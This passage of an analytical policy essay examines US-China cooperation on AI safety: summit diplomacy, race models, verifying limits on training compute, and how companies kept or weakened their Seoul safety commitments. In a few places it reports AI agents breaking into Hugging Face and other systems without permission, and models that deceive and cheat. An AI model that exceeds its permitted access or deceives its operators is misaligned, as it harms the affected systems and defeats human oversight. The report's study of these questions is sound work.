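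Concern spread further after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September the leaders of Finland, Norway and other countries called for mandatory tests, and in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned about losing control of superintelligence. Fear of what the models could do had brought safety back into diplomacy, but it had not led the United States to support a global body.

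### The thaw and the incidents

The 2026 talks have two obvious causes, which arose at about the same time. Trump and Xi were meeting more often and on better terms, and AI agents were breaking into real systems without permission.

Trump told reporters on 15 May that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in cannot have started the talks. Mythos could have started them, because it had already alarmed officials by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos's abilities within six to twelve months, which gave Washington a practical reason to talk to Beijing soon.

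The incidents more plausibly affected what the two governments discussed. According to Stan, the May meeting produced no signed agreement on guardrails. Just before the meeting, MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the two countries to work against misuse, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In September, after the break-in, the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents. Notification suits accidents like the one at Hugging Face much better than crime or terrorism, so the break-in probably influenced the proposal.

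Relations had also improved the previous autumn, yet the two governments announced no talks about AI's risks, although Xi mentioned AI in Busan as a possible subject for cooperation. This slightly favours the view that fear of new models made the difference. But Busan was a short meeting about an urgent trade war, and the presidents may have had no time for AI. The Geneva talks of 2024 also followed a friendlier meeting between presidents, in California, which suggests that better relations help.

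The record contains no alarming incident during a serious breakdown in US-China relations, so it doesn't show how the two governments would respond to one. If the Hugging Face incident had happened in April 2025, when tariffs were above 100%, Beijing and Washington might have talked out of fear or accused each other of an attack.

### Where analysts disagree

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues that rivalry is the obstacle to cooperation. According to Tech Times, he wrote in May 2026 that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He said that American experts came to the earlier talks to discuss safety, while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls. In his view, China's first priority is to catch up. McGuire has experience of those negotiations, but only from the American side, and a Chinese official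 might answer that it is reasonable to raise chip restrictions with the country that imposes them.

MacCarthy and Schonander are more hopeful. They argue that experts in both countries already agree in general terms on the harmful uses of AI and on reasonable countermeasures, and point to unofficial meetings that have continued since 2019. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said before the September meeting that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. If so, shared fear can bring rivals into talks. However, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the two presidents finished without a formal AI agreement.

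McGuire and Brookings disagree less than they seem to. McGuire explains why the two powers agree on so little, while Brookings explains why the civilian summits turned from safety to wider use of AI. Rivalry could easily be the main cause of the first and a minor cause of the second. It also helps explain why governments have avoided promises that would require inspections, because inspections could expose a company's secrets to a rival.

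### What so few cases can decide

There have been only four civilian summits and three military ones, each with a different combination of host, guests and text. The US administration changed once in that time, on the day DeepSeek released R1. Comparing the Seoul and Paris AI summits therefore cannot separate the effects of a new president, a stronger competitor and a French host. The two summits of February 2026 come closer to a fair test, but because one of their texts was military, they cannot show how much rivalry mattered to the civilian summits.

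The evidence suggests that the hosts' aims best explain why the civilian texts lost their safety language, and that the change of government best explains why the United States turned against global governance. Rivalry probably matters most to military AI and to promises that would need inspection. But the new American administration disliked regulation partly because it believed it was in a race, so the effects of rivalry and the change of government can't be completely separated.

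Two events in 2027 could improve the comparison. If the truce lapses on 10 January and the dialogue on AI continues, the dialogue will look less dependent on the thaw. If Switzerland puts dangerous models back on the agenda in Geneva in June, the American response will show whether the United States objects to safety commitments or mainly to the international bodies that might enforce them.

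## Whether rivals can cooperate on safety without losing advantage

Two governments can fear the same disaster and still refuse to slow down because each expects the other to continue. Whether refusing makes sense depends on how much a state gains by racing alone, how likely a disaster is, and how well each side can observe the other's actions.

### An illustration with two states

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each choose either to restrain their AI developers or to let them race. If there were no danger, each state would get 6 if both chose restraint and 4 if both raced, because racing is expensive. A state that raced alone would get 10, and the other would get 2. A disaster would reduce each state's result by 100, whoever caused it, so each percentage point of risk lowers each state's expected result by 1.

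| | Both restrain | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster | 6 each | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 4 each |
| 2% risk if one races, 3% if both do | 6 each | 8 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| 5% risk if one races, 6% if both do | 6 each | 5 for the racer, −3 for the other | −2 each |

With risks of 2% and 3%, a state always does better by racing. It gets 8 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is not enough, because each state would do better by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

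With risks of 5% and 6%, a state does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 6 and racing yields 5. If the rival races, racing yields −2 and holding back yields −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable once both states expect them. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so the outcome depends on trust and verification.

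Verification can also help when the risk is low, provided that it works quickly. Suppose that when one state is caught racing, the other starts racing too, which removes the first state's advantage and leaves both with a payoff of 1. At the lower risk, a cheat then gets 8 if undetected and 1 if caught. Keeping the promise yields 6, so cheating is worth less on average once the chance of being caught is above about 29%. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still make the agreement worth keeping, but they would have to detect the rest before the cheat was too far ahead for the other state to catch up.

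The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the lower risk estimates, it will race whatever the other does. If the other state knows this, it will race too, even though it believes the higher estimates and would have preferred to hold back. Shared scientific reviews therefore have more strategic value than they seem to. A report that persuaded both governments that the higher estimates were right would change what each wanted to do, without any negotiation over limits.

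### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a fuller model of this problem. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for weaker engineers by skipping precautions.

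The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

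Armstrong and his colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table below gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

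| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and here more competitors make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability has to choose its precautions for an average race. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see when a rival is close, and it has to reduce its precautions until the rival would gain nothing by reducing its own even further. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with an enmity of 1, chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

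When capability matters little and the teams don't much mind losing to each other, however, they are safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capability that varies by up to 0.5, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

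This result concerns information about capability. It is not evidence against letting rivals inspect each other's precautions, because the teams in the model make no agreements and never see those precautions. It does suggest that inspectors should try not to reveal how close the rivals are in capability. Such discretion may matter little in practice, because companies publish their AI models' test scores and American engineers can download many of the best Chinese models.

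### Which safety work rivals can share

A government may worry that it will strengthen its rival merely by working with it on safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divided this worry into four risks:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
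- It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a way into shared software.

Sharing safety methods can improve rivals' AI in general, because some of these methods also make better products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful to customers, so a company that shares an improvement in the method helps its competitors.

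Bucknall and colleagues assessed four kinds of work for these risks. They judged that rivals could most easily cooperate on ways to verify claims about AI and on written protocols, such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. They thought shared infrastructure and joint evaluations would be harder, but did not advise governments against either.

In the paper's assessment, protocols are well suited to cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what is already widely known. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on which facts a report should contain, without giving each other access to a model. A state may still push for wording that favors its own companies. The paper cites China's enforcement of international telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely promoted, but calls such misuse the exception.

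Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research can also train a more powerful model, and software for running experiments works for any experiment. Programs that only organise tests are less sensitive, and institutes in several countries already use two of them, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

The risk of helping a rival varies more across evaluations than across any other kind of safety work. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to get its best possible performance, and their techniques could directly improve a rival's models. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers have since built it into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.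 These problems hardly arise with tests for false or biased answers. They are also smaller in tests of systems that monitor a model while it works, which could matter a good deal as more companies use AI agents.

This ranking rests on expert judgement, and the paper did not try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do. That is a serious limit, because work can be safe to share precisely because it achieves little. Agreeing on the definition of an incident puts neither side at a disadvantage, but it doesn't prevent incidents. Governments would learn much more from joint tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, but rivals would find those tests the hardest to run together. So far institutes have tested models jointly only within a network that does not include China.

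Researchers have been less cautious than governments. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, according to the same paper. Most American work on AI safety still has no foreign co-author. These contacts show that countries can share safety research during a rivalry, but most of what they share is published science, which a rival could read anyway.

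### Checking a limit on training

Restraint in the worked example often depends on verification. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that no company would train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, count the chips in them, and establish what they had been used for. They would also need some assurance that there were no chips elsewhere.

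Finding data centres and counting their chips are the easier tasks. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors could compare the chips they find with manufacturers' sales records and spot-check particular shipments. They would need permission to enter the building, but no scientific advance is required. Smuggled chips or many small sites would make the count less reliable.

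It is much harder to know what the chips have calculated, because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Some engineers have proposed hardware that would record or limit a chip's work, but Bucknall and colleagues described this as at an early stage in 2025. The hardware would have to keep working in a building owned by someone with a reason to tamper with it. Designing it jointly would also be difficult, because each side might have to explain how its chips work, and either could leave a hidden flaw that let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

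Other methods would check the model itself. Researchers have worked on ways to confirm that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset, and on audits whose results an outsider can check without trusting the auditor. Programmers have used mathematical proof for decades to show that some software meets its specification. Such proofs are already difficult for large ordinary programs, and the paper called these methods "severely underdeveloped" for machine learning and inadequate for language models. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will never deceive its operators, so nobody could verify a treaty that promised this.

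In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they would report incidents. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

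Embedded evaluators could detect AI progress that can't be found by counting chips. In the November essay, Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company could make much of the progress toward this through small experiments and better methods, without any training run large enough to exceed a limit on computing power. An evaluator who sits in the company's meetings has a fair chance of noticing such progress.

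But an American evaluator inside an American company proves little to Beijing, which would have to trust both the evaluator and the American government. American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese evaluator. The method is close to ready for use within one country, but using it between rivals would require inspectors whom both governments accept, and neither has offered to admit any.

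Limiting what inspectors can see can make them more acceptable. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the members agreed in advance how sharp the pictures could be. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on providing its own. An AI inspector might similarly carry an approved device that measures one thing, such as how many chips of a certain kind are running, and records nothing else.

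A limit on computing power is a better subject for a first agreement than a promise about how models will behave, partly because large training runs take months. If inspectors discovered a run over the limit when it was half finished, the other government would still have time to respond.

### What the Cold War precedents can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while they aimed thousands of weapons at each other. Supporters of AI agreements often cite this cooperation, and three examples of it come closest to current proposals.

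During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried written messages because speech through an interpreter is easier to misunderstand. In June 1967, while Israel was at war with its neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to a damaged US ship, not joining the war. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have misread what they saw on radar.

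An AI incident channel closely resembles the Moscow-Washington hotline, since both are inexpensive links for use in a crisis. But when President Johnson used the hotline to explain the movements of American aircraft, he commanded those aircraft, while a president today would have to rely on a company's account of its AI agent. The other government must also be willing to listen. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

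In the early 1960s the United States also shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. It had good reason to share them because Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not start a war. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. They suggest that a state might likewise protect itself by sharing a reliable way of stopping AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval.

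However, the United States had a working lock to share, whereas no developer has a method that reliably keeps a very capable model under control. A lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would make it a better product and perhaps a better weapon, so the country that invented it would have more reason to keep it to itself. This precedent applies best to simple precautions such as a procedure for shutting down an escaped agent.

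In the third example, the two countries signed a treaty in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. After the scientists had compared their methods, the governments could settle the rules for verification, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

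The scientists tried out the measurements before their governments had agreed on how to use them. American and Chinese engineers could do something similar by testing a chip-counting device in one data centre in each country while the machines run ordinary commercial work. They would learn whether the device could be fooled, without either government having promised to limit anything.

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run sends out no signal that reveals what the model can do. Governments also carried out all the nuclear tests themselves, and there were few enough to examine one by one. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took sixteen years to come into force, and a limit on AI training that took half as long would probably describe chips and methods that nobody used any more.

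### Amodei's case for a protected lead

Some people think the United States can slow down safely only if it first ensures that China is well behind. Amodei made this argument on 12 September 2026, when he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Current models deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can study, and he thought that spending an extra year or two on this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

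Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. China limits how much the companies can do alone. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei believes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He thinks those projects would then take the risks that American companies had tried to avoid, and that even if they succeeded, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

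Amodei therefore wanted a longer American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from copying American models without permission. According to *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Chinese coverage, he believed these measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

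The racing model partly supports this argument. When every team knows where the others stand, a leader with a longer lead takes more precautions, because no rival can overtake it by being reckless. A company whose nearest competitor is two years behind can spend six months testing a model and still be ahead.

Amodei expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos within six to twelve months, which explains why he wanted a longer American lead as well as Chinese cooperation. If the lead is roughly that long, it is too short to provide the year or two he wanted for research. Slowing down by a year would also use up a year's lead, and American companies would then need a new lead, or an agreement with China, before they could slow down again.

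The length of the lead is also hard to measure. Bauschard points out that one country may have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles, and that the lead in models could pass from an American company to a Chinese one within a month. A rule that lets companies slow down by exactly the length of the lead would require someone to decide how to measure it, and companies eager to continue would probably choose the measure that made China look closest.

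### Whether anyone would use the lead to slow down

Amodei's plan depends on a country with a comfortable lead using it to be careful. President Trump wants the lead for its own sake. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he described calls for the government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Washington could easily adopt the chip controls and ignore the slowdown, which would restrict China without gaining anyone time for safety.

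American companies also race against one another. If OpenAI is three months behind Anthropic, a two-year lead over China does not make Anthropic feel any safer. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. A longer lead over China would make a deal between the companies safer for the country, but it would not make them agree to one.

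Anthropic has a commercial interest here because Chinese developers sell cheaper competing models. It had made a similar case in a paper about 2028, crediting export controls with helping to defend the democracies' lead in computing power. Its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the company would also give up revenue by slowing down. But chip controls would help its business even if the slowdown never happened.

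Keeping the lead may be difficult in any case. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Chinese developers have kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions. China can respond to tighter controls by restricting rare earth exports, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out. If Beijing exploited that dependence, controls meant to slow China could slow American developers too, which would be an uncontrolled way to reach Amodei's slower pace.

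### China's objection

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. KPBS reported that Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Sputnik, Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, called it contradictory to say that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back and extend the American lead.

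The offer is unattractive to Beijing. China would have to accept limits that kept it behind, perhaps permanently, in return for a promise that the United States would be careful. China has no way to check whether the United States would use the time for safety research or to improve its models in secret. In the worked example both states give up the same thing when they hold back, but under Amodei's plan China would give up its chance of catching up while the United States would give up only part of its speed.

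The Soviet Union rejected a similar offer in 1964, when the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was well behind at the time, and it entered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969, when it had nearly caught up. This counts against the hope that a wider gap would make China more willing to accept limits. One case proves little, but a freeze on AI would also commit the weaker side to staying behind.

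An opponent that expects to fall permanently behind may also act rashly. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as humans and wanted to act before their advantage became lasting. He calls this the danger of a "closing window". The danger is speculative, and a Chinese government that doubted the American claims would have no reason to take the risk. But the plan works only if Beijing believes the lead matters, and a firmer belief makes early action more tempting.

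### Whether controls destroy trust

Other critics worry more about trust. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He accepted that the case for export controls might be sound, but wanted negotiators to stress what both countries stand to lose. He cited research finding that people become less willing to cooperate with an adversary against a common threat when they hear it described negatively, though the research covered public opinion and not the leaders who would negotiate. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier Amodei essay, went further, arguing that Amodei's hostility to China helps create the danger he fears.

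In the racing model, a leader's safety level rises with its lead and falls with enmity, meaning how much a country minds the other winning. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls extend the lead to 0.4 without changing enmity, safety rises to 0.8. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. Controls therefore improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured either effect for the United States and China, and enmity between them depends on more than insults and chip controls.

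There is some evidence that controls and cooperation can coexist. Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, including the year Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI within two weeks of Amodei's essay, while restrictions on the best chips were still in force. Trump and Xi met in November, the day a new American chip rule took effect. The claim that controls destroy trust is too strong if it means that rivals under restrictions will refuse to talk.

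The promises China has accepted so far, on warnings and on human control of weapons, require few concessions and no inspections. A limit on training AI models would require far more trust. If American inspectors asked to see a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would reasonably suspect that the findings would help Washington write its next restrictions. The United States could reduce that suspicion by promising not to use inspection results for export controls, but it would struggle to prove it had kept the promise.

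Export controls also affect how easily inspectors could work. If both countries trained their models on the same few kinds of chip, engineers could build one recording device for all of them, and manufacturers' records would show roughly where the chips had gone. Restrictions encourage smuggling, which hides chips from any later count. They also give China more reason to develop its own chips, and Washington would know less about the number and design of those. Some proposed devices would work with any kind of chip, which would avoid part of this problem, but they too are at an early stage.

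On the other hand, the controls give Washington something to trade. Beijing has asked for looser chip restrictions, and the United States could offer a limited supply to data centres that accept inspection. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn how companies used it. If inspectors found an illegal training run, the United States could stop deliveries. China might refuse, since it has been willing to do without some American chips to build up its own industry. Washington would also have to treat its lead as something to bargain with, which neither Trump nor Amodei has proposed.

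## Whether commitments made at summits last

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors check compliance with a limit on AI training, so cooperation on AI safety still depends mostly on voluntary promises, many of them made at summits. Such a promise can fail in four ways: signatories withdraw, they weaken the promise, they don't keep it, or no organisation continues the work between meetings. Governments weakened their summit declarations, removing most of the language on dangerous models within two years. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024, are a better test of whether promises last because they include a deadline and duties that outsiders can check.

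### What the companies promised

The text announced by the UK government contains eight commitments. The companies would assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe the precautions that would keep each model below them. They would also give specific staff the responsibility and resources for this work, and report publicly on their progress.

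In the fourth and most demanding commitment, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precautions could keep its risks below the thresholds. No government has accepted a comparable duty at any AI summit.

The companies kept a good deal of discretion, however. Each one sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them very high may never reach them. The companies also wrote that their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve", provided they publish their reasons. This flexibility is sensible in a young science, but it also covers the commitment not to develop a dangerous model. A company could drop that commitment, explain why, and still claim to have kept to the text.

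Every company was to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it would manage severe risks, before the French summit in February 2025.

### Who kept the promise

Sixteen companies joined the commitments made at the Seoul summit and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research group that tests AI models. Membership has held up well, but nobody removes a company for breaking its promise, so it is easy to remain a member.

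Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework, and the deadline, set for the Paris summit in February 2025, seems to have helped. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that month, just before or as the summit opened. The other eight have not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six are Mistral (France's leading developer), Inflection AI (United States), the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

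A published framework may still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "may consider".

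Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did much worse at defining how much risk they would accept, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods doesn't fully explain the low scores.

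These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. The standard is also hard to meet, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and her colleagues disclosed that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, harm caused by products, and protection for whistleblowers, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different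 panel might have given higher grades, though perhaps with a similar ranking of companies.

The table shows both sets of scores. The overall score is on the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | Joined the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Framework score | Overall safety score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | 2.28 |
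| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | None | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | None | 0.33 |

Z.ai, which did not keep the promise, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which never made it. Mistral, which also joined the commitments, came last. An outsider can therefore learn little about how careful a company is from whether it joined. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add safety controls themselves. That may explain part of its grade, but an open developer can still publish a framework, as Meta did in 2025.

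### Chinese companies and their own commitments

Of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework, none of the three Chinese ones did so, compared with 12 of the other 17. With so few companies, the difference may not mean much. But the Chinese companies also had less reason to comply, because their government had endorsed neither of the Seoul texts and presumably never asked them about the promise.

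Chinese companies have also made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). They promised to assess models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. In July 2025, five more companies joined an updated version that called for closer assessment of the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

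These commitments are fairly close in substance to what companies promised in Seoul, but it is hard to know whether anyone has kept them. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or help with cyberattacks, but it did not publish the findings, so foreign governments have to take the tests on trust.

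Chinese developers may take the danger seriously despite this silence. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute found no one from the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind among the signatories. Its reviewers criticised Z.ai for "complete passivity" in leaving safety to the Chinese government. Relying on the government may be rational for the company, because Chinese regulators, unlike a summit, can stop it from offering a product.

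### Frameworks that became weaker

Several of the companies that did publish frameworks later changed them. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and included specific capability thresholds. In the final version, published in August, xAI removed the thresholds and said only that it "may" give outside testers more information. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but it gave outsiders no way to tell whether it did.

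Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. One of its thresholds covered AI that greatly speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, the company compared the speed only with "historical rates". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale, but if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the total risk can keep growing even if no single release adds much.

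The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 the four highest-ranked companies in its index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable, which meant pausing if those measures weren't ready. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. It would now only consider a pause, and the decision would depend partly on its competitors' behaviour.

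Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. Governments are reluctant to go first for the same reason. A laboratory that pauses alone loses customers, income and researchers, while less careful laboratories carry on and may reach the dangerous capability first. On this argument, Anthropic could have made the world less safe by keeping its old promise.

METR's policy director called Anthropic's change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without triggering an alarm. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues gave the company some credit for publishing its reasoning at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they changed their own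 frameworks.

Anthropic's case is good evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary promise, because the company itself cited competition and its rivals were moving in the same direction. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company that would lose a lot of money by pausing has an interest in believing that a pause would do no good. The case is much weaker evidence about great-power rivalry, because Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

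An earlier episode shows that a promise is easier to keep when it lets a company continue its work. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. As its policy required, it activated stronger security and better protection against misuse, which cost money, and it released the model. A duty to stop could have made Anthropic lose its position in the market, and the company later gave up that duty.

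A conditional promise might still be useful. A promise to stop if others do is more believable than a promise to stop regardless, and matching offers could lead to an agreement. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that all of these offers depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, so each can support a pause in principle without ever having to carry one out.

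### From summit promise to law

The Seoul commitments did not create an organisation to check compliance. The British government keeps the list of signatories, and outside groups such as METR do most of the tracking. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes guidance on writing safety frameworks.

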